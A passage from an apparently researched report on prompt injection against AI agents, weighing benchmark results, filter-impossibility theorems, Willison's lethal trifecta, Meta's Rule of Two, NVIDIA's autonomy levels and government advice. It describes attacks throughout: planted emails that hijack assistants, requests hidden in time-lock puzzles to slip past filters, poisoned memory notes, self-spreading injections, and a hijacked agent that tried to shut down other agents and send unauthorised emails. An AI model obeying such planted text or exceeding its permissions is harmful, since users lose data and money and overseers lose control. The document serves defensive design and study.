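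Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic has stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests for the same reason. Gray Swan tries to keep the competition difficult by repeating it with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection, lists five rounds between January and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents. This bounty tests a model together with the software around it. Anthropic had included results from a live bounty in earlier system cards, but was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

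### Text that the user pastes in

Benchmarks can miss a weakness if they don't test the route by which injected text reaches the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 in every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported in the model's system card. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested.

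However, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says the model did worse on this than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but reports finding no figure for the size of the difference.

The two findings are compatible because the standard tests plant injections in web pages, files and other material the agent fetches with its tools. The software labels this material as a tool result, but pasted text, such as the productivity article in OpenAI's example, carries the user's label. A model that gets better at resisting injections in tool results doesn't necessarily get better at resisting them in pasted text, and may even learn to rely too heavily on the label.

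The same malicious message could therefore be more dangerous when the user pastes it into the chat than when the email assistant opens it in the inbox. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results, so they would catch the pasted version only if Anthropic also applied them to users' messages. A check on the assistant's actions could stop the harm in both cases.

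## The argument for capping autonomy, premise by premise

A developer could decide how much an email assistant may do alone by looking at how it usually behaves, or by asking how much damage an attacker could do after hijacking it. The argument for the second approach has four premises:

1. Nobody can rely on a model to tell instructions from data, or to refuse every disguised request.
2. Nobody can fully vet open-ended input before the model reads it.
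3. An attacker who hijacks an agent can do whatever its permissions allow.
4. Some of that harm is irreversible, and attackers can repeat it at scale.

The conclusion is that developers should base an agent's autonomy on what the worst successful attack could do, however well the agent behaves on average. People who accept the premises still disagree about whether this means banning some agents, capping the worst possible loss, or weighing likely losses against benefits.

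### Can models learn to tell instructions from data?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns developers not to rely on the comparison that gave prompt injection its name. SQL injection can be fixed because databases can keep commands and data separate, but a language model only predicts the next token, so prompt injection has no equivalent fix. Training, detectors and markers around untrusted text are all attempts to add a separation that the underlying technology lacks.

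David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He says developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection.

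OpenAI took a similar view that month after attacking the agent in its own ChatGPT Atlas browser. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email got it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent to resist such attacks, but its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

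In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used security guidance. These three opinions are not independent evidence, because they all rest largely on the fact that models read everything as one sequence of tokens. *SecPO* (2026), an October paper that presents a defensive training method, also warns that stronger attacks may defeat the method.

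The best evidence on the other side is that no attack got past Claude Opus 5 in 129 browsing scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits two layers of protection, one that scans incoming text for planted instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. If each layer misses one attack in 20, and the misses are unrelated, only one in 400 gets past both. But an attacker who knows about both layers will look for text that seems harmless and leads to an action that seems routine. The forged €90 electricity bill might pass both checks because it looks like a bill.

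The model explains only part of the browsing result. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Sonnet 5 (0.93% of attempts) than against Opus 5 (3.7%). The safeguards can also fail. In August 2026, Willison discussed a case in which auto mode allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. Claude hadn't followed planted instructions, so this wasn't a classic prompt injection and doesn't contradict the browsing result. Willison concluded that unattended agents still need a sandbox.

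Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, has become somewhat more optimistic. In August 2025, he wrote that "zero agentic AI systems" were secure against these attacks (*We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Schneier on Security). In July 2026, he responded to Opus 5 by writing that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases" (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier on Security).

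A reader objected that the paper Schneier cited was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security in January, Schneier and Barath Raghavan had already written that nobody knows whether a model can be immune to prompt injection when commands and untrusted text share one channel.

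The first premise doesn't require that defense be impossible, though. A developer who gives an agent the ability to empty a bank account needs good grounds for believing that attacks will fail, and a test in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios isn't enough. The evidence on jailbreaking supports the premise more strongly, since AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had examined by December 2025.

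### What filters can miss

If the model can't reliably recognise an attack, a developer might screen each prompt with a separate filter first. Companies like filters because they are cheaper than retraining a model (*Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. A filter has to be smaller and faster than the model it protects, so the model can finish some computations that the filter can't.

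The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. Opening the standard version requires calculating

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes, $r$ is a random number, and $\bmod\ n$ means the remainder after division by $n$. The solver squares $r$, takes the remainder, squares that, and so on $t$ times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can take a shortcut.

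We can choose $t$ so that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and make the whole prompt indistinguishable from an innocent one to any fast filter. The filter must then either let the harmful prompt through or block innocent prompts too.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which many cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model and works without seeing the model's internals. Innocent prompts must vary enough for a disguised harmful prompt to blend in. The filter must accept most innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

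Ball and colleagues also had to invent the vulnerable model, which looks for a hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys the message inside. They accept that this behaviour is contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited contrived-looking flaws before. In 2016, someone stole over $60 million of the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that any model on sale would solve such a puzzle and obey the message. Quanta Magazine's statement that the results should hold for any filter-based system goes further than the theorem, which proves only that some models can't have a reliable filter.

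The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards such as Anthropic's probes, which read the protected model's internal activations, or a rule against paying new accounts, which works without interpreting the prompt. Nor does it estimate how often real attacks succeed.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that filters on a model's output can fail even with more computing power than the model, but only when harm is hard to recognise. One example is a long business plan that subtly excludes certain kinds of customers. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Harm in an agent's actions is often easy to recognise. For example, software can readily tell when a bank statement is going to an unknown address.

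*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. Suppose such a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged, and a tiny change in a prompt causes only a tiny change in the rewritten version. The defence must then also leave unchanged any prompt exactly on the threshold between safe and unsafe that has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The output for that prompt stays on the threshold instead of becoming strictly safe. Real text changes in steps, so the paper also proves versions that don't depend on gradual change. These results don't rule out better training, new architectures, or defences that sacrifice some usefulness.

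Greater computing power won't help a filter when the text lacks the information it needs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, and the right response depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose everything the agent can see is the same in both cases, and it pays with probability $p$. It then pays a fraudulent claim with probability $p$ and blocks a genuine one with probability $1-p$, so

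$$p + (1-p) = 1.$$

Making the agent more cautious reduces one kind of error and increases the other by the same amount. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that every agent will face such indistinguishable cases, and they accept that a trusted source can remove the ambiguity. For instance, the agent could ask the department head. But each way of checking covers only some claims, and attackers can keep inventing new claims.

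They also tested an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. An automated attacker wrote emails that falsely implied permission and revised them after each failure, making up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The assistant's instructions prohibited it from asking the user before sending, which removed the easiest way to check a claim of permission, so the high figure is partly a result of the assistant's autonomy.

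### What a hijacked agent can do

David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection could be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. This overstates the usual damage, because a hijacked model may still refuse some requests, but it is a sensible assumption for design because nobody knows in advance which ones. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) builds a formal method on a similar assumption. It assumes the worst possible model behavior and compares the agent with a version whose model never obeys untrusted content. The rest of the system has to make up for the difference between the two models.

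Permissions can also be wider than they look, as they were for Cline's bug-sorting agent. Fogel described attacks that were easier because the list of approved commands already included every command the attacker needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case from research by Shapira and colleagues in which an outsider gained control of a document that an agent treated as its rules. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. It needed no new technical access because it already had the tools for these actions.

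Some actions are hard or impossible to undo. A bank may recover a payment, but an agent can't take back a medical record it has sent to a stranger. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible, but an attacker will probably aim for an action that is both irreversible and valuable.

Attacks can also spread. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published on Schneier on Security, describes prompt injection as the first step of longer campaigns. In one research demonstration, planted text made an email assistant copy it, along with private data, into new drafts. When users sent the drafts, the text reached other people's assistants. It spread fairly slowly, but having a person send each email did not stop it.

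Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the third and fourth premises are about an agent's agency and the conclusion is about its autonomy. As with jailbreaking, removing a tool can reduce the worst-case harm even when more user involvement would not. The premises therefore support limiting what an agent can do without a check that the attacker can't control, such as a person's approval or a rule in the payment software.

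### People are deceived too

One objection is that companies give authority to people who sometimes fall for fraud, so an agent shouldn't have to be impossible to deceive. A November 2026 case study in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "fraud"* describes criminals who got into a luxury hotel's reservations inbox, copied genuine refund requests and had fraudulent ones approved. Telling the staff not to trust strangers' emails would have been useless, because answering those emails was their job. Schneier and Raghavan mention a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees.

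OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. A filter that looks for such attacks has to detect lies, often without the necessary context.

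OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software limits how much a customer can receive. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a person in the agent's position would work under. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person, though such a model may be too expensive for some uses.

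This comparison supports a cap. The company limits refunds, even though most of its workers are competent and honest, to reduce the loss when somebody deceives one of them. Human fallibility is therefore a poor objection to limiting agents, though it is a good objection to banning them.

Schneier and Raghavan think people still have better defences than models. Instinct makes people careful about actions they can't reverse, experience teaches them whom to trust, and employers train them to refer odd requests to a manager. People also tend to stop when something feels wrong, and models are less likely to. But Schneier and Raghavan blame some of the models' weaknesses on training and engineering, which companies can change, and they don't test people and models on the same attacks.

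Some of their claims already look too strong. They say that models don't learn defences from repeated interactions, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that past interactions can help. When the context window held no earlier requests from the sender, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. When the window held a history of legitimate requests, the share fell to 7.0%. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

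The more lasting differences arise after a deception succeeds. A hotel clerk who believes a false story may approve a few refunds before a colleague notices, while an agent can work through thousands of messages in that time. Fogel warns that attacks can unfold in minutes or hours, so monitoring has to be as fast as the agents.

A fraudster who fools one clerk also has to start again with the next, who has a different temperament and may have heard about the fraud. Copies of a model have the same weights, so a text that works on one is likely to work on many others. Using several companies' models only partly solves this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried their best emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on other models, without changing them. The emails succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. Copying also helps defenders, because a company that finds the weakness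 can update every copy at once, whereas retraining thousands of clerks takes months.

Accountability is harder to compare. Clerks have a reason to be careful because they can lose their jobs or be prosecuted, and agents face no such threat. Feng and colleagues note that responsibility for an AI system's actions is also harder to trace. But the hotel case suggests that human organisations have this problem too, since the hotel's owner, operator and brand shared responsibility for security and none was clearly accountable.

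The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* criticises OpenAI's comparison for shifting responsibility to users, who can learn to spot scams but can't fix a technical flaw in the model, which only OpenAI can do. The criticism fits some of OpenAI's advice for Atlas, which asks users to limit which accounts the agent can access and to avoid broad instructions. It fits the customer-service example less well, because the employer has to build the limits there.

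### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call for more than a cap in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale doesn't require this ability. The nightly inbox summariser is at Level 5, but it isn't fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, because its developer decided everything it can do.

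Their scale has five levels, based on how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest, the model has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, it also decides which branch the program takes, then how to use tools, then when to continue. At the highest, it creates and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys and product marketing, and examined how each level affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy.

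The argument for capping autonomy is strongest on security. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that can write and run any code could write its own code for contacting them. Developers then have no complete list of the agent's possible actions from which to calculate the worst possible loss.

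They also cite an incident in 1980, when American computer systems wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The incident supports keeping people in control, but it also shows the value of independent information, since someone who saw only the faulty display would have had little reason to doubt it.

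Mitchell and colleagues' qualitative analysis of values identifies ways that agents could cause harm but doesn't measure how often they do, so it can't establish that the risks exceed the benefits in every case. The ban they propose also wouldn't cover every agent that writes and runs its own code. If a sandbox reliably blocks network access and protects the user's files, a coding agent inside it is still working within predefined constraints.

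Feng and colleagues' five levels show that developers don't have to choose between full autonomy and none. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, and prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control. They disagree mainly about whether the highest level is ever acceptable. Even this difference may be small, because the sandboxed agents that Feng and colleagues would allow might not count as fully autonomous for Mitchell and colleagues.

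Restrictions also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues themselves give the example of an agent that helps a blind person use a busy staircase, where waiting for approval at every step would defeat the purpose. A defence can also make an agent worse at security work. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, to report suspicious emails, it flagged 54.6% of the attacks, while the model it was based on flagged 89.8%. Neither model obeyed the planted instructions, so in this test the extra training brought no benefit to offset the lower detection rate.

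The four premises therefore justify banning autonomous agents only where nobody can limit the damage, as with an agent that can run any code on a computer connected to valuable systems.

### Worst case or expected harm?

A developer who rejects a general ban still has to choose a rule for setting limits. Under an expected-harm rule, the developer multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds up the results, and grants a power if its benefits exceed that total. Under a worst-case rule, the developer refuses any power that could cause a loss too large for anyone to absorb, however unlikely that loss is.

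Suppose a company with a million users must decide whether each user's email assistant can pay up to €100 or up to €20,000 without approval. An attacker who hijacks an assistant takes the full amount once. The assistants face 100,000 ordinary attacks a year, and 0.2% of them succeed, which is the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Each year there is also a one in 1,000 chance that someone finds a text that works on almost every assistant and hijacks 100,000 of them before the company can stop the payments. Apart from the 0.2%, these figures are invented.

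| | €100 limit | €20,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss from ordinary attacks (200 successes) | €20,000 | €4 million |
| Loss if a mass attack happens (100,000 successes) | €10 million | €2 billion |
| Expected loss per user per year, from both | €0.03 | €6 |

If the higher limit saves each user €50 worth of time a year, the benefit is about eight times the expected loss, so the expected-harm rule favours it. But if the company and its insurers can cover at most €50 million, the worst-case rule forbids it, because €50 million spread over 100,000 hijacked assistants allows a limit of only €500 each.

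The expected-harm calculation depends heavily on the chance of a mass attack, which nobody knows. If the chance is above about 2.3% a year instead of 0.1%, the expected loss at the higher limit exceeds €50 per user and the answer reverses. A benchmark can't measure this chance, because it depends on how many people try and how quickly the company notices. It also depends on the limit, since criminals will work much harder for €20,000 per victim than for €100. Past losses at the lower limit would therefore be a poor guide to losses at the higher one.

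A worst-case rule doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks succeed, but one can imagine a terrible worst case for almost any power an assistant has. A single email could end a marriage or reveal a trade secret, so a developer who applied the rule to every conceivable loss would have to stop the assistant from sending email. The rule is workable only with a stated loss threshold, such as the €50 million in the example, and with limits that the model can't override. Meta's Rule of Two is one attempt to turn this kind of reasoning into a simple test.

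The threshold should also cover losses to people other than the user, or it would permit an assistant that a jailbreaker could use to harm thousands of strangers. It should apply to the combined losses from all copies of the assistant, because a well-insured user may be able to bear a €20,000 loss, but 100,000 such losses on the same afternoon could bankrupt the insurer.

Of the three conclusions, capping autonomy by the worst case is the best supported for losses that are irreversible or too large to compensate. For other losses, expected harm is the better guide, because users would lose more than they gained if the system refused every small risk. At the €100 limit, for example, the company could refund the €20,000 a year lost to ordinary attacks, much as banks refund card fraud.

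The company could raise the cap to €20,000, even if the model remained just as easy to deceive, by getting better at stopping mass attacks. If it could reliably halt one after 2,500 payments instead of 100,000, the worst case at that limit would fall from €2 billion to €50 million.

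## Rules that tie autonomy to exposure

A cap in euros works for payments, but a leaked medical record or a deleted folder is hard to price. Security researchers and companies have therefore proposed rules that base an agent's autonomy on what it can read and do instead of on estimated losses.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can then plant text in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it to them. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails even when the text has completely misled the model.

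The email assistant has the whole trifecta as soon as it can read the inbox and send a message, because the inbox holds private mail and any stranger can write to it. The outward channel is easier to overlook. A tool that loads an image or a web page can send data out in the URL, as in EchoLeak, and so can a link that the user clicks.

Willison listed more than a dozen products with this flaw, going back to April 2023. The companies had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Users who connect tools from different makers through MCP can't count on such a fix, because no single company controls the connected tools. One GitHub tool had all three parts by itself, since it could read bug reports that anyone might have written, open private projects, and publish proposed changes to code. Willison advised these users to avoid combining the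 three parts at all. He distrusted products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because he considered 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant with no way to send data out could still delete the user's mail or pay a forged bill.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, widens the test to cover other kinds of harm. It also borrows from a rule for programmers of Google's Chrome browser, who should not combine untrustworthy input, an error-prone programming language and high privileges in one piece of code. For agents, the three properties are:

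- A: processing untrustworthy input
- B: access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: changing state or communicating externally

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session. A new session starts with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

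B and C are broader than Willison's versions. B includes systems such as a company's live servers, and C includes any change the agent makes to the outside world, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the change for this reason.

One of Meta's three examples besides email is a travel assistant, which has A and B because it searches the web and holds the user's personal details. Meta restricts C by having the user confirm every booking and deposit. The assistant may also open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself, so it can't hide data in an address.

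A research assistant reads pages from any website (A) and fills in forms (C), so Meta limits the private information it can see (B). Meta also runs the assistant's browser in a sandbox without the user's logins and tells the user how their data might be shared. An internal coding agent has access to live systems (B) and changes them with few human checks (C), so software filters everything it reads according to who wrote it, to keep out untrusted material (A). People can restore material that the filter wrongly blocked.

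Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the one in this report's electricity example. An attacker sends a spam email containing instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property from the assistant stops the attack. The next table applies Meta's three versions of the assistant to paying the electricity bill.

| Properties | What the assistant can do alone | What it can no longer do alone |
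|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read all mail and prepare the payment | Pay, or write to anyone outside a trusted list |
| A and C | Browse the web and fill in forms in a sandbox, for instance to compare tariffs | Read the bill, use the user's accounts or pay |
| B and C | Read mail from trusted senders, reply and pay | Read a first email from a new plumber, or open an unfamiliar web page |

The A and B version is closest to the original assistant because it does everything except approve the payment. But the developer must close every outward channel, including images and links. The A and C version is useful for research but not for paying bills.

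The B and C version saves the most time on routine bills, but its safety depends heavily on which senders the user trusts. Meta suggests close friends as trustworthy senders, but a friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account. Filtering by author, as Meta does for its coding agent, would be safer than filtering by sender but harder, because an email can quote several people.

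An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C so that it can use the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The email assistant could look up tariffs this way, disconnect from the web, and then compare them with the user's bill. The session includes all three properties, but an attacker can't steal the bill because the assistant is already disconnected when it reads it. Reconnecting afterwards would remove this protection, because the context window would then contain both the private bill and anything planted on the websites.

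### Objections to the Rule of Two

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and described the rule as a minimum safeguard against the worst results of prompt injection.

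Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent but requires developers to know which systems an agent can reach. Cline's bug-sorting agent might have looked like an A and C agent, but it also had B because the shared storage gave it a route to the publishing credentials.

The reply also covers only harm to the agent's own user. A hijacked research assistant could still post spam on other people's websites, and Meta lists spam among the risks the rule doesn't address.

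An A and B assistant can also mislead its user. If a planted email makes it report that the power company has a new bank account, the user might pay the attacker and lose as much as if the assistant had made the payment. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome, but the harm depends on what the user does with the answer.

Memory creates a different problem, because the rule applies to one session at a time. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, raises the question of whether C includes changes to an agent's own stored notes. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's email on Monday, in a session with A and B, and saves a note that the power company has changed its account number. On Tuesday, in a session with B and C that is supposed to contain only trusted text, it loads the note and pays the wrong account, even though each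 session followed the rule on its own.

The rule can handle this if developers treat the note as untrustworthy input, so that loading it gives Tuesday's session property A. But an assistant that reads strangers' mail every day would soon have few notes it could use without supervision. A person could review the notes, or the software could restrict what they can contain. A note limited to "bill due on the 14th" can't carry an instruction, although the date could be false.

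The most practical objection is that people want assistants with all three properties, and Google already offers one. Meta accepts that the rule will fit some popular uses badly, such as background processes where human supervision would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI agents can eventually do the supervising.

The Rule of Two allows this because it accepts any reliable means of validation, but it doesn't specify how reliable the validation must be. A developer could cite as evidence the browsing test in which no attack got past Claude Opus 5 with auto mode on. Willison's standard would be much stricter. In November 2025, after reading Nasr and colleagues' results on adaptive attacks, he called the rule the best practical advice available and doubted that reliable defences would arrive soon. Some newer designs relax the rule by controlling how untrusted data moves through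 the agent, so the agent can have all three properties without giving an attacker a complete route.

The rule also does little against a malicious user. A jailbreaker who wants to defraud pensioners can use a B and C assistant that reads no strangers' mail, and the jailbreaker will approve any message it prepares. Developers could count the user's text as untrustworthy input, but the supervision would then have to come from someone other than the user. Meta acknowledges that its rule is not sufficient against "attacker uplift", the help an agent gives to people who want to do harm.

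### NVIDIA's levels

The Rule of Two treats agents with the same properties alike, whether they follow a fixed script or choose every step themselves. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* (2025) instead grades systems by how freely a model's output can change the sequence of actions. This matters because untrusted text can influence that output. The table gives an email example for each level and the main controls NVIDIA recommends.

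| Level | How the system chooses its steps | Email example | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one model call | The user pastes in an email and gets a summary | Ordinary software security |
| 1 | Several steps run in a fixed order | A program fetches the day's mail, summarises it and saves the result | Order the steps so that untrusted data can't reach sensitive tools |
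| 2 | The model chooses between branches at fixed points | A model sorts each email as a bill or a newsletter, and a set routine handles each type | List every path, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider human approval |
| 3 | The model chooses tools freely, revises its plan and decides when to stop | The full email assistant | Clean untrusted data, track where it goes, and consider human approval |

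Developers can list all the paths through a Level 2 system because it has no loops. A Level 3 agent can repeat and combine steps. If it has five tools and makes $k$ calls, there are

$$5^k$$

possible sequences of tools, which is 25 for two calls and almost 9.8 million for ten. The real number is larger still, because each call can have different contents.

NVIDIA therefore recommends taint tracing for Level 3. The software marks a session as tainted once untrusted data enters it, then blocks sensitive tools or requires the user to authorise them again. In a simple version, let $u_i$ be 1 if the text added at step $i$ is untrusted and 0 if it isn't. After $k$ steps the taint is

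$$T_k = \max(u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_k).$$

The assistant can use a sensitive tool without approval only while $T_k = 0$. One email from a stranger sets $T_k$ to 1 for the rest of the session, because the model might draw on that email at any later step. NVIDIA describes taint tracing as almost intractable for Level 3 systems in general, because loops can carry untrusted data to any other part of the system.

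In the electricity example, the first search adds four emails to the context window, so the payment needs approval. If the user had typed the amount and account number and the assistant had opened no mail, it could have paid without asking. The Rule of Two, read strictly, would still require supervision because the assistant can read untrusted mail, even though it hasn't in this session. Taint tracing is therefore less restrictive for the same tools, but only if the software reliably identifies which data is untrusted.

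NVIDIA also recommends cleaning untrusted data as it arrives. This works well when the software can reduce an email to a date and a number, but it is much less dependable for free text, where it misses attacks for the same reasons filters do.

NVIDIA's scale and Feng and colleagues' user-role scale can rank the same system very differently. NVIDIA's indicates how hard it is for a developer to work out where untrusted text could lead, while the user-role scale indicates when a person could intervene. A program that summarises the inbox every night in a fixed order is at Level 1 on NVIDIA's scale but Level 5 on the user-role scale, because nobody is involved. Agents that operate a computer are at NVIDIA's Level 3, the top of its scale, but Feng and colleagues put one of them, OpenAI's Operator, at Level 2, where the user can take over at any point.

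Neither scale measures danger by itself. NVIDIA argues that most of the risk lies in the tools, and that the main risk from an agent without sensitive tools is misinformation, however complex the agent is. A simple system can also be dangerous. For example, a script could read the amount and account number from any email that looks like a bill, and then pay it. The script would be at NVIDIA's Level 1 because it follows a fixed order, but it would pay the forged €90 bill every time. The low level makes this flaw easy to find, but the developer still has to fix it.

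### What governments advise

National cyber agencies consider both what an agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. The most detailed advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Published in May, it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests they consider whether they could drop a low-value process instead of automating it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security publishes its own edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September.

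The agencies recommend least privilege, the old security principle that each program should get only the access its task requires. They warn against an email assistant that can write to any inbox, or a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings. Access should expire when the task ends, and software should check permissions at every request, because an approval given when the agent started may no longer be appropriate. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

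One of their scenarios shows how permissions can accumulate. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can handle purchasing, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions, so the company is slow to notice.

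The agencies want a human to approve high-impact actions and any action where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of a network. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This would rule out an assistant that asks before paying only when its model judges the payment unusual.

They also advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They suggest requiring approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and adding a person for high stakes. Approval by several agents gives less protection if they all run on the same model, because they share its weaknesses.

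The agencies say organisations should increase an agent's autonomy gradually and reduce it again after failures. Until standards mature, they say, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This is sensible for a government department, but the advice to avoid sensitive tasks would rule out most personal email assistants, since almost every inbox contains something sensitive. A successful trial period is also limited evidence of security, because a capable attacker may not have tried yet.

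The agencies' advice covers malicious users better than Meta's rule does. In another scenario, a dishonest employee asks an agent that installs security updates to clear the firewall logs as well. The agent complies because it has broad write access. The Rule of Two could allow this agent to have both B and C if it reads only employees' requests. Narrower permissions would stop the deletion, and so would holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, as the agencies advise.

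In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began by asking for advice in January 2026 through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that existing security principles still apply but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the commenters' most common requests, which are not CAISI rules, included least privilege, monitoring with a way to reverse an agent's actions, and human oversight that increases with risk.

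More recent American documents use the term "super intelligence" for AI systems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including shutting down unwanted activity and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The NIST centre that helped write it has a new name and is apparently CAISI's successor.

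They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. They define an incident as an agent breaking its limits without instructions from its operator or an attacker, so a successful prompt injection would not count. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of deliberate attacks on agents and possible defences, which is open for comment until 18 December.

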